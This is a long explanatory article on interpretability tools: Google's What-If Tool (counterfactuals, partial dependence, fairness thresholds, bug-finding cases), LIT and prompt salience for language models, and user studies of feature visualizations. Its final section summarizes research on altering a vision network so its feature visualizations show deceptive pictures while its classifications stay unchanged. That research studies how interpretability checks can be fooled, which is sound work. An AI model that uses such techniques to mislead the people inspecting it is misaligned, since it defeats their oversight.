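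### Why both zero and $20,000 point to high income

For the person with the $3,411 gain, the nearest counterfactual for the neural network was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. This is puzzling because raising the gain had made the network predict high income, yet it also predicted high income for a similar person with no gain.

The age or the working hours might explain it. To check, the user needs to vary the capital gain alone. A partial dependence plot does this automatically. For a selected person, the tool sets one feature to a series of values, keeps the others fixed and plots the model's score at each value.

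The linear model's curve only rises because the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so extra capital gain always pushes the score in the same direction. Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* reports that the neural network's score drops as capital gain goes from zero to about $3,000, while large gains push it close to 1. The selected person's capital gain of $3,411 was near the bottom of this dip, so a large enough change in either direction could raise the score.

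The tool's summary of the data suggests why the network learned this. About 90% of people have no capital gain, and the rest have gains ranging from very small to almost $100,000. Google PAIR suggests that the network learned to ignore a zero and rely on the person's other features, but to associate a small gain with low income. This explanation is more convincing than the What-If Tool paper's remark that zero gains indicate high income, because about three quarters of people earned less than $50,000, so most of those with no capital gain must have had low incomes.

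### A dip that the default plot can miss

By default, the tool evaluates a numeric feature at ten equally spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If capital gain runs from $0 to $99,999, the step is:

99,999 / 9 = 11,111

The tool therefore tests the model at $0, $11,111, $22,222 and so on. The whole dip lies between the first two values, and the plot joins their scores with a straight line. A user would see a curve that seems to rise steadily, much like the linear model's, and would still have no explanation for the zero-gain counterfactual.

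Setting the range to $0–$9,000 by hand reduces the step to $1,000, so the plot includes $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000. This works well if the user already suspects that something happens at low values. Here the odd counterfactual or the summary of the data could raise that suspicion.

Missing the dip can also affect which plots a user looks at, because the tool can sort features by how much the score varies. For a numeric feature, it adds up every rise and fall along the line. If the score goes from 0.6 down to 0.3 and then up to 0.99, the total is 0.99. If the grid skips the low point, the total is 0.39.

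The tool can also draw a global plot, which averages the curves of all *N* people in the data:

PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* *f*(person *i* with the feature set to *v*)

Here *f* is the model's score. Statisticians usually reserve "partial dependence" for this average and call one person's curve an "individual conditional expectation", as in scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*. The average can hide differences between people. If longer hours raise the score by 0.2 for half the people and lower it by 0.2 for the other half, the global plot is flat even though the feature affects everyone.

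### Slicing by two features

A model that does well overall may do badly for some groups. In the tool's performance tab, the user can choose a feature such as sex and see the model's accuracy and errors for each group. If the model predicts whether a person has a high income, a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to have one, and a false negative is a person wrongly predicted not to.

Users can also divide the data by two features at once, such as sex and race, which can reveal differences in accuracy that dividing by one feature would hide. Suppose a model is right for 95% of white men and Black women but only 85% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 90% for men, for women, for white people and for Black people.

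In the census example, both models were more accurate for women than for men. Ding and colleagues point out that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 89th for women and the 88th for Black people. A model that predicted low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the models had learned more about women's incomes. Ding and colleagues' own logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall.

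Small groups are also a problem. Black people make up 9.6% of YData's profile, so a sample of 500 would contain about 48. If 12% of them earned more than $50,000, the share of high earners that the model finds would be calculated from about six people, even before dividing them by sex. One different prediction would change that share by about 17 percentage points. The tool can handle roughly 100,000 rows of this kind of data, so users have little reason to rely on 500 for such comparisons.

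### Choosing a threshold

A score becomes a yes-or-no prediction only when somebody sets a threshold, and the right threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. The user expresses this as a cost ratio *r*, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. The tool then finds the threshold that gives the lowest total on the loaded data:

total cost = *r* × false positives + false negatives

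Google PAIR's walkthrough suggests a ratio of false-positive harm to false-negative harm of 0.25 for an early medical screening test, where missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. For a door that unlocks when it recognizes a face, it suggests a ratio of 3, because letting in a stranger is worse than making the owner use a key.

If each score were an accurate probability, so that 0.7 meant a 70% chance of high income, users could calculate the best threshold instead of searching for it. Let *r* be the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. For a person with probability *p* of high income, a positive prediction has an expected loss of *r* × (1 − *p*), and a negative one has an expected loss of *p*. The positive prediction has the lower expected loss when *p* is above *r* / (1 + *r*), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2.

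The walkthrough used a different linear model and data on 5,000 people. For these ratios, the tool set thresholds of 0.4 and 0.77. The gap suggests the model's scores weren't accurate probabilities, though some of it may be due to chance. The tool fits the threshold to the data loaded into it, so Google PAIR advises checking the threshold on a larger test set.

### Five strategies and what they equalize

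The tool can also set separate thresholds for different groups. It offers five strategies for models with two classes:

| Strategy | Thresholds | What must be about equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | One for everyone | Nothing |
| Group thresholds | The cheapest one for each group | Nothing |
| Demographic parity | One per group | Share of people predicted positive |
| Equal opportunity | One per group | Share of truly positive people predicted positive |
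| Equal accuracy | One per group | Share of predictions that are correct |

Google PAIR's walkthrough illustrates demographic parity by imagining that a bank approves loans for everyone predicted to have a high income. With one threshold for all, the bank would approve 28% of men and 10% of women. To equalize these shares, the tool tries thresholds for one group in steps of 0.01 and finds the threshold for the other group that gives the closest approval rate. Of all these pairs, it keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The numbers of people below are approximate:

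| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| Approved with one threshold | 28% (920) | 10% (170) |
| Threshold for demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Approved with demographic parity | 16% (530) | 16% (270) |

About 100 more women and 390 fewer men would get loans. The bank would now refuse a man with a score of 0.7 and approve a woman with a score of 0.15. The model would also wrongly reject more men with high incomes and wrongly approve more women with low incomes.

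In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the outcome is more common in one group than the other. In the census data, men have high incomes more often than women, so even a model that never made a mistake would fail to meet demographic parity.

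A single threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Hardt and colleagues note that a model can often infer a protected feature from others. In the census data, the values "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column usually reveal a person's sex. This complicates the approach Weinberger describes in *Playing with AI Fairness*, where an imagined expert would remove gender and anything that stands in for it from the data, then hold everyone to the same standard.

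The census example may also be misleading about how much these strategies reduce accuracy. Ding and colleagues moved the income cut-off and found that achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000 than near $50,000.

### Two meanings of equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as follows, where *Y* = 1 means that a person truly belongs to the positive class, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model predicts this, and *A* is the group:

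P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

For loans, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. The What-If Tool paper cites this work but words the definition differently, requiring similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model *predicted* to be positive. This would be precision, P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1), the share of approved people who repay.

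An example in Google's *Fairness*, part of an online course, shows that the two can come apart:

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, predicted positive | 6 | 3 |
| Truly positive, predicted negative | 12 | 6 |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | 10 | 6 |
| Share of truly positive people found | 6 / 18 = 33% | 3 / 9 = 33% |
| Share of positive predictions that are correct | 6 / 16 = 38% | 3 / 9 = 33% |

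The model satisfies Hardt and colleagues' definition but not the one in the tool's paper. The paper's wording is probably a slip, because Wattenberg and Viégas, two of the tool's creators, had already explained the idea correctly with Hardt in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. Weinberger also gives the right definition at first, but later describes equal opportunity as being wrong equally often about the people approved. A user who needs to be sure can calculate both shares from the counts the tool displays for each group.

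### Edits can create impossible people

The easiest edits often produce unrealistic data points. If a user changes a married man's sex to "female" but leaves his relationship as "husband", the combination is one that probably almost never appears in the training data. The census data also records education as both a category and a number, which always correspond, so changing only the category makes the two entries contradict each other. The model will still return a score, but that score may be a poor guide to how the model treats real people.

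A partial dependence plot shows the results of many such edits. If the selected person has a doctorate, a plot of age from 17 to 72 includes a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and a global plot averages over many such people. Even a possible edit can be unlikely, because the other features stay fixed when some of them would normally change too. For example, someone who goes back to university for a master's degree will be older afterwards and may have a different occupation.

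Wachter and colleagues ran into impossible values too. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a poorly chosen distance measure, their optimizer produced an earlier grade average of 8.4, far above the usual maximum of about 4. It also produced values such as 0.3 for race, which is only ever 0 or 1 in the data. They fixed this by restricting race to 0 or 1 and rescaling the distance. In a second example, on diabetes, they also kept every feature within the range of the training data. The What-If Tool's default plots stay within the observed range as well, but this doesn't prevent impossible combinations of ordinary values.

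Wachter and colleagues have a good argument for changing features independently in some cases. A person may want to know whether an error in their record affected a decision, and a typing error in the capital gain column would not change their age or occupation. They also argue that an accurate causal model of how the features depend on one another is very hard to build, let alone explain to the public, and that simple counterfactuals are useful without one.

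An edit that nobody could make in real life can also show how a model behaves. For the two Black students among the five examples, the closest counterfactuals changed the student's race to white as well as the exam score. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depended on race.

### A neighbour is not a cause

The nearest counterfactual is somebody in the data, so it avoids impossible people. But this person usually differs from the selected person in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which differences affected the prediction. In the census example, the user could copy the neighbour's age, working hours and capital gain into the selected person's record one at a time, then in pairs. Three differences give only eight combinations, including the two original people, so it is practical to test them all, but ten differences would give 1,024.

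If a single edit changes the prediction, it shows a cause only within the model. In one example from the walkthrough, changing a person's age from 42 to 48 raised the score from 0.472 to 0.510, enough to change the prediction to high income. This doesn't mean the person will earn more than $50,000 in six years. The model learned that older people in a 1994 survey tended to earn more, and it may be using age as a stand-in for something else.

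Finding out what causes high incomes takes a different kind of analysis. *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) tested all 256 combinations of eight features from the same census data, using a statistical criterion meant to separate causes from mere associations. It selected age, education, marital status and occupation, but not weekly working hours. The result depends on the method's assumptions, and capital gain was not among the eight features, but it illustrates how a feature could help predict income, and strongly affect a model's score when edited, without being a cause of income.

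Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that the word "counterfactual" invites this confusion. In the What-If Tool, it means another person in the dataset, whereas researchers who study causation, such as Judea Pearl, use it for a claim about what would have happened to the same person under different circumstances.

### Later methods for plausible counterfactuals

Later software aims to keep counterfactuals realistic while still making only small changes. The manual *Package {counterfactuals}* (Dandl and Hofheinz, 2026) covers several such methods for the programming language R. *WhatIf for Classification Tasks*, which describes one of them, cites the What-If Tool. Like the tool, the method searches the data for real people, but it returns several instead of one and lets the user limit each feature to an allowed range. For example, a user could exclude anyone younger than the selected person,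 since people cannot become younger.

A method called NICE finds the nearest person with a different prediction, then copies that person's values into the original record one feature at a time until the prediction changes. This automates the test that a What-If Tool user would have to do by hand. It usually changes fewer features than copying every value, but the resulting record may again describe an impossible person.

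Other methods generate new data points, as Wachter and colleagues did, but with more constraints. DiCE produces a varied set of alternatives and lets the user choose which features may change. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* demonstrates it on the same census data. A method from the software company Seldon pulls the generated point towards a prototype, a typical example of the desired class. This discourages odd combinations of feature values, since typical examples seldom have them.

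Researchers commonly judge a counterfactual by how close it is to the original and how few features it changes, according to a catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI. Both measures can favour an inconsistent edit. For example, changing "male" to "female" but leaving "husband" alters only one feature, so it scores better than a consistent edit that changes both.

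## Faults found with the What-If Tool, and its successor for language models

The census models were built for demonstration. Wexler and colleagues also describe three cases in which people loaded their own models into the What-If Tool and found something they hadn't expected.

### A feature that never reached the model

A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how features affected a regression model, which predicts a number, that the company already used in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test data points, edited some by hand and looked at partial dependence plots, which show how a prediction changes as one feature varies. For one feature, the curve was completely flat for every data point the researcher tried, although they had expected it to matter a lot.

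A flat curve can have several causes. The model might have learned to ignore the feature because another feature carries the same information, or the plotted values might have missed the range where the feature matters. The researcher suspected that the model never took the feature into account, checked the surrounding code, and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model when it made predictions in production.

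Engineers call this kind of mismatch training-serving skew. Suppose a model has learned to predict 10 + 3*x*, but the serving code always replaces *x* with zero. A data point with *x* = 5 should get a prediction of 25 but gets 10, and editing *x* doesn't change the prediction. The error varies with *x*, so the predictions may look merely inaccurate rather than broken.

The bug had gone unnoticed for some time. Tests that ran the model with its training code would have missed it, because that code did supply the feature. The edits exposed it because they passed through the same faulty step as real requests.

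### Measurements in the wrong order

A software engineer used the What-If Tool to compare two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement, the time since then and some other features. The second version was trained on newer data, prepared with slightly different code.

The tool showed that the first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer then plotted the value to be predicted against the earlier measurement for both sets of training data. In the first set, the value to be predicted was almost always higher. The engineer did not expect this and did not see it in the second set. An investigation of the code confirmed that a bug had swapped the first and last measurements in the first set.

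Ordinary error metrics had looked reasonable because the same code prepared the training, validation and test data, so all three had the same swap. The engineer said, "The model was just solving a different problem." In a made-up example, the measurement typically falls from 150 to 140. The swapped data show it rising from 140 to 150, so the model learns to add 10. In a test on swapped data, it predicts 150 from 140 and appears to be right. For a real patient who is now at 150, it predicts 160, when the true value will be 140.

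Any charting software could have drawn the second plot. The What-If Tool helped by showing that the two models' predictions differed in a consistent direction, which gave the engineer a reason to look at the data. If both models had used the faulty code, their predictions would probably have agreed and the bug might have gone unnoticed.

### Boston police stops

A group of MIT students used the What-If Tool to study whether the Boston police were fair in deciding whom to search or frisk. They trained a linear classifier on a sample from a public dataset of more than 150,000 police encounters between 2011 and 2015. The classifier predicted whether the police searched or frisked the person, and its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and location, and the officer involved.

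The students loaded other encounters from the dataset and explored those with scores near 0.5. Apart from the date and time, many encounters differed only in the officer from their nearest counterfactual, the most similar encounter with the opposite prediction. The students realized that changing only the officer would flip many predictions. Age, gender and race also mattered, as they had expected, but they concluded that the officer mattered most.

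A linear classifier can produce this result because it gives each officer a weight and adds that weight to the contributions of the other features. Suppose the other features add up to −0.3. An officer with a weight of −0.5 brings the total to −0.8, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.31. An officer with a weight of 0.9 brings the total to 0.6, for a score of 0.65.

The counterfactuals are good evidence that the model used the officer's identity, but weaker evidence that it was the most important feature. If the tool treated the officer as a category, a different officer would add very little to the distance between two encounters, just as a different occupation does in the census data. With 1,000 equally active officers, it would add 0.001. The search would therefore favour encounters with a different officer. Predictions with scores near 0.5 are also the easiest to flip.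 Comparing the linear model's weights directly would have been a better way to rank the features.

The result is only indirect evidence about the police. An officer with a high weight may frisk people more readily than colleagues do, or may be sent to situations that are more dangerous in ways the other inputs don't capture. An officer with few recorded encounters could also get a high weight by chance. Unless the students added combined features, their linear model gave each officer the same weight in every encounter, so it couldn't represent an officer who frisks Black people more readily than white people. Comparing the records of officers who work in the same area on the same shifts would give more direct evidence, though it would still leave out encounters that nobody recorded.

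The students also compared racial groups using equal opportunity. They concluded that white people had the most advantage, Hispanic people had a slight advantage, Black people had a slight disadvantage, and Asian people had a significant disadvantage. But this analysis treats the officers' recorded decisions as the right answers. If the police frisked somebody for no good reason and the model predicted the frisk, the prediction counts as correct. The comparison can therefore show how well the model reproduces police decisions for each group, but not whether those decisions were fair.

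### Predicting sight after a year of injections

Wexler and colleagues chose these cases to present their own tool. Abbas, O'Byrne and colleagues (2022) used it independently in *Evaluating an automated machine learning model that predicts visual acuity outcomes*, a study of patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The patients had a form of macular degeneration in which fragile new blood vessels leak and damage the centre of the retina. The models predicted whether an eye would score at least 70 on a vision chart, the UK standard for driving, one year after injection treatment began.

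The researchers had data on 1,631 eyes and set aside 15% for testing. They built one model with Google's automated machine-learning service and another by hand, and the two performed almost equally well. They then used the What-If Tool to divide the test results by ethnicity. The automated model identified 69.0% of all the eyes that would have good outcomes, but only 56.3% of those in Asian patients.

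Abbas and colleagues used the tool to lower the threshold for predicting a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.4. They report the results for Asian patients as percentages, which match these counts for a group of 31 eyes:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes identified | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Good outcomes missed | 7 (22.6% of all 31) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Poor outcomes predicted to be good | 2 (6.5%) | 4 (12.9%) |

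The finding is fragile because it rests on only 31 eyes. If the model had identified two more good outcomes, its rate for Asian patients would have been 68.8%, almost the same as the overall rate. The researchers acknowledge that good outcomes were more common among Asian patients in the test data (16 of 31) than in the training data (48 of 139). A model that had learned the lower share would tend to predict too few good outcomes on the test data. The new threshold also needs checking on other patients, because the researchers chose it using the same 31 eyes.

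Abbas and colleagues also looked at individual patients. The model wrongly predicted a poor outcome for an 81-year-old Asian man, and when they changed his ethnicity to British, it predicted a good one. But he was a borderline case, since a very small change in his initial vision score would also have flipped the prediction. They ask how doctors should decide when to overrule a prediction like this.

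One partial dependence plot was more reassuring. In it, the predicted chance of a good outcome rose most steeply for initial scores between 55 and 65. Patients gain about 7 to 11 points on average in the first year of treatment, so treatment is most likely to decide whether a patient reaches 70 for those who start in this range.

### From table rows to sentences

The What-If Tool suits tabular data better than text. In a collection of film reviews, for example, every text is different, so the tool's default distance measure ignores the text and the tool draws no partial dependence plot for it. A user can edit a review and run the model again, but gets little help in deciding what to change.

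Google released the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) in 2020 for models that process text. In their announcement, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) explain that the tool builds on lessons from the What-If Tool. Google later renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool, and PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* lists support for images and tables as well.

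Users can edit a text by hand or have LIT generate variants of it, which the developers call counterfactuals. These are new texts, unlike the What-If Tool's counterfactual examples, which come from the loaded data. LIT can swap words such as "great" and "terrible", paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, or search for small changes that make the model fail. A salience map colours each word by its estimated importance to the prediction. Another display plots the texts by their embeddings, the activation vectors the model computes for them, using UMAP or a similar method. Users can also compare two models, or two texts, side by side.

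To connect a model to LIT, a developer writes a short piece of Python code that lists what the model can return. If this includes gradients or embeddings, LIT offers the displays that need them, so it is not strictly a black-box tool. LIT handles less data at once than the What-If Tool, about 10,000 examples compared with roughly 100,000 table rows.

### "Not the ultimate" and "not the worst"

In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) showed how the tool's parts work together by testing whether a version of the language model BERT understood negation. The model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers searched the data for sentences containing "not" and found 56, all of which the model had classified correctly.

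This doesn't prove that the model understands negation. If most of the 56 sentences are negative, a model could do well by treating "not" as a negative word. The researchers therefore looked more closely at one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." A salience map suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, so they changed each in turn:

| Version of the sentence | Prediction |
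|---|---|
| It's not the ultimate… | Negative |
| It's the ultimate… | Strongly positive |
| It's not the worst… | Mildly positive |

The second version shows that "not" affects the prediction, but this would also happen if the model treated "not" as a negative word. The third version is more informative because "not" and "worst" both usually sound negative, yet together they produced a positive prediction, so the model had learned something about how the words combine. One sentence can't show how general this is, but a user could check by making the same edits to many sentences.

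In another example, Tenney and colleagues used many sentences to test a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The sentences came in pairs that were identical except for the pronoun. In "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", "he" refers to the customer, and so would "she". The researchers used LIT to select sentences where the pronoun referred to someone in an occupation in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. The model was right for 83% of the male pronouns but only 37.5% of the female ones. The online tutorial *Gender Bias in Coreference* gives 91% and 37%. Because the contexts are the same, the gap is strong evidence that the model relies on stereotypes about who does these jobs.

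LIT can also use embeddings to search the training data for the source of a model's mistake. One news summarization model wrongly wrote that a cricketer was replaced as captain "by former captain". The researchers retrieved the 25 training examples with the most similar embeddings and found "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They suggest that such examples taught the model the phrase. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since articles about cricket would often mention captains anyway. Retraining the model without those examples would test it properly.

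### Finding the faulty part of a prompt

Developers now often adapt a general language model by writing a long prompt instead of training their own model. A prompt may contain rules, worked examples and a question, and when the answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which part caused the error. Sequence Salience, a module for LIT, highlights the parts of a prompt that seem to have influenced a chosen part of the answer (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024, *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*).

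For each earlier token, the program computes the gradient, which measures how small changes to the token's vector would affect the model's prediction of the selected text. The token's score is either the length of the gradient or, much like the attributions in Activation Atlas, the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector. Because a long prompt has too many tokens to inspect one by one, the program can add up the scores for each word, sentence or paragraph.

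Adding up token scores favours long passages. A sentence of 20 tokens scoring 0.02 each totals 0.4, while a phrase of three tokens scoring 0.1 each totals only 0.3. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but say that it didn't seem to be a major problem in their examples.

One example is an imagined app that recommends dishes from a menu. A diner who can't eat eggs is considering quiche lorraine. The model, Google's Gemma, correctly notes that the dish contains eggs but still says it's worth trying. When the developer selects this recommendation, the salience map strongly highlights a line from one of the worked examples in the prompt. The line correctly says that onion soup contains onions, which the diner in that example dislikes, but the next line says "You have to try it." This was probably a copying mistake by the developer, who corrects it.

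The map highlights the line above the mistake, so the developer still has to read on and notice what is wrong. The paper also doesn't give the model's answer after this correction, so the example doesn't prove that the mistake caused the bad advice. The developer next adds a rule that the answer must be clear about dietary restrictions, and the model replies that the dish is not suitable. The map highlights the new rule, as the developer would hope.

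In a third example, Gemma made a mistake in a maths problem, and the salience was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. The developer guessed that the calculation notes in the prompt were interfering and removed them. The salience then concentrated on the right numbers, but the model still got the answer wrong. Tenney and colleagues say that most salience methods don't causally predict what a model will do, and they recommend them only as a guide to what may be worth changing.

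Users can also enter the answer they wanted and see which parts of the prompt would favour it. In the menu example, a developer could enter "Not recommended" and look for instructions to strengthen. All of this needs gradients, which companies generally don't provide to people who use their models online. Sequence Salience initially supported Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, whose weights anyone can download. The release notes for LIT 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) reproduces, also list Google's Gemini among the models for its prompt-debugging workflows and describe simpler ways to run LIT on Google Cloud.

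### Maintenance in 2026

The What-If Tool still exists but shows little sign of maintenance. RepositoryStats dates its last release, version 1.8.1, to 12 October 2021, and PyPI's *What-If Tool notebook widget* still listed that version as current in November 2026. According to the index ecosyste.ms, the repository changed in September 2024 and was still unarchived in May 2025.

Users can also no longer open the tool from TensorBoard, a dashboard for machine-learning experiments, which used to be one of the main ways to open it. Around version 2.13, TensorBoard's developers redirected users to LIT to avoid errors caused by an incompatible software library. Their release notes describe the What-If Tool's plugin as "unsupported" and LIT as "supported". The official guide *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still describes TensorBoard as a way to open the tool. Anyone who wants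 to use it today will probably need the notebook version and older software packages.

LIT is newer, but its releases have also stopped, at least for now. Version 1.3.1, still the latest in November 2026, came out on 20 December 2024, according to Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2024). PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes it as under active development by a small team, but nearly two years without a release suggest that this is out of date. Version 1.3.1 requires the numerical library NumPy in a version older than 2.0, so it may conflict with current packages unless users install it separately. They may also have to write their own code to connect models released since 2024.

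## Experiments on whether the displays are reliable and help people find faults

Most examples in the papers on these tools are successes that the developers picked. Other researchers have tested parts of the displays more systematically, measuring how well people can read optimized pictures, how flat maps distort data, and whether investigators with interpretability tools find faults planted in a model.

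### Optimized pictures against photographs

If a feature visualization explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new photographs will activate that neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In the main version, participants saw nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They then picked which of two new photographs they thought would activate the neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time.

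In some trials the reference pictures were feature visualizations. In others they were ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. People did better with the photographs:

| Reference pictures | Correct with feature visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment, 10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment, 23 people) | 72% | 91% |
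| One strong (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and neurons hand-picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

Feature visualizations do contain information about a neuron, since participants without any reference pictures performed close to chance. Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues respond that explanations of a network are mainly meant to show how it handles natural images. This is a good answer for Activation Atlas and Summit, which people use to understand how a network classifies photographs.

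The last row is the most relevant to an activation atlas, which shows one picture per cell. But it doesn't directly estimate how well people read an atlas, because an atlas picture represents an average activation vector instead of one neuron.

### Which part of a photograph matters

Optimized images are supposed to separate what activates a neuron from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs that strongly activate a neuron in InceptionV1. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a different part of each with a plain square. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to lower it as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more.

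The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each type of reference picture. Workers with no reference pictures were right 60% of the time, compared with 67% for those with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% for those with photographs or the other alternatives. A person who always chose the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63% without knowing anything about the neuron. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers, so carelessness or inexperience probably doesn't explain the low scores.

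Optimized pictures therefore gave no measurable advantage at the task they were supposed to be good at. However, the test was fairly coarse, because the square was 90 pixels wide and covered about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. It could easily cover both a dog's eyes and much of its fur, and then knowing the cause precisely would not help much.

### Less extreme photographs

Both experiments used photographs with extreme activations, which makes the task as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) first repeated this easy version on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In every network, photographs helped people more than feature visualizations did.

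The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the photograph that activates a neuron most with one from the 99th percentile, which still activates the neuron more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

People who seem to understand a neuron may therefore understand only its most extreme responses. An activation atlas starts from activations that ordinary photographs produce, so it could be more representative, but the researchers did not test atlas pictures.

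### A flaw in the test, and a newer one

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can do well on this kind of test without understanding what the neuron detects, because the weakly activating pictures let them answer by elimination. If those pictures show corn, for example, a participant can reject the photograph with corn in it.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal little about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer scores higher when each network's baseline is subtracted.

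This flaw does not overturn the main result of the 2020 study, because photographs also helped participants more than feature visualizations did when they saw only one strongly activating picture and could not answer by elimination.

In the newer test, participants see a feature visualization, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature is active. They then click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. Let *p* be the share of pixels where the feature is less active than at the click, and *m* the share where it is less active than average. A click on a spot with above-average activation scores:

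score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If a feature is active only in a small area, 80% of the pixels might be below average. A click with *p* = 0.9 would then score 0.75, compared with 0.9 if only half the pixels were below average.

The researchers used this test on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and a related test in which people described features in words. They analysed responses from 377 participants. Four of the models were foundation models, which their developers train for general use, and two learned only to classify labelled images. The median click scores, out of 100, were:

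| Model | Type | Click score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Classifier | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Classifier | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71 |

People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score. A developer who judges a display by how clear users find it could easily choose the wrong one.

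Models whose features were active in small areas tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although this is based on only six models. The scoring rule can't explain this, because it puts such features at a disadvantage. Random clicks would average only 0.35 in the first example above, compared with 0.5 in the second.

*VITAL* (2025) introduced a feature visualization method that people found easier to understand than earlier ones in a study with 58 participants. When participants described the pictures in a few words, the median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher for the new method. For a tool like Summit, a comparison with ordinary photographs would be more useful.

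### Networks altered to produce false pictures

A clear picture can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that the feature visualizations of its final layer changed completely while its classifications stayed almost the same.

Suppose they want the output unit for "feather" to produce a picture of a doughnut. They add a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that somebody is optimizing. This is an easy distinction, because optimization starts from random noise and never arrives at anything like a photograph. With *F* for the original feather unit, *D* for the doughnut unit and *k* for a very large number, the new units work like this:

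*B* = max(0, *D* − *k* × *E*)

*C* = max(0, *F* − *k* × (1 − *E*))

*A* = *B* + *C*

Unit *A* takes the place of the feather unit. With *k* = 100 and made-up activations, it behaves as follows:

| Input | *E* | *F* (feather) | *D* (doughnut) | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Image during optimization | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the input is a photograph, unit *A* copies the activation of the feather unit. During optimization, the program can raise *A*'s activation only by raising *D*'s, so it draws a doughnut. The researchers did this for the whole final layer and could also make the pictures show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for an optimized image.

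Their second method needs no classifier. Optimized images activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that switch on only above the highest activation that photographs produce. If photographs never push a neuron's activation above 20 and an optimized image raises it to 60, a unit with a threshold of 20 stays off for every photograph but strongly affects the optimization. In ResNet-50, this made the optimized images for all 512 neurons of one layer look nearly the same, without changing the network's accuracy.

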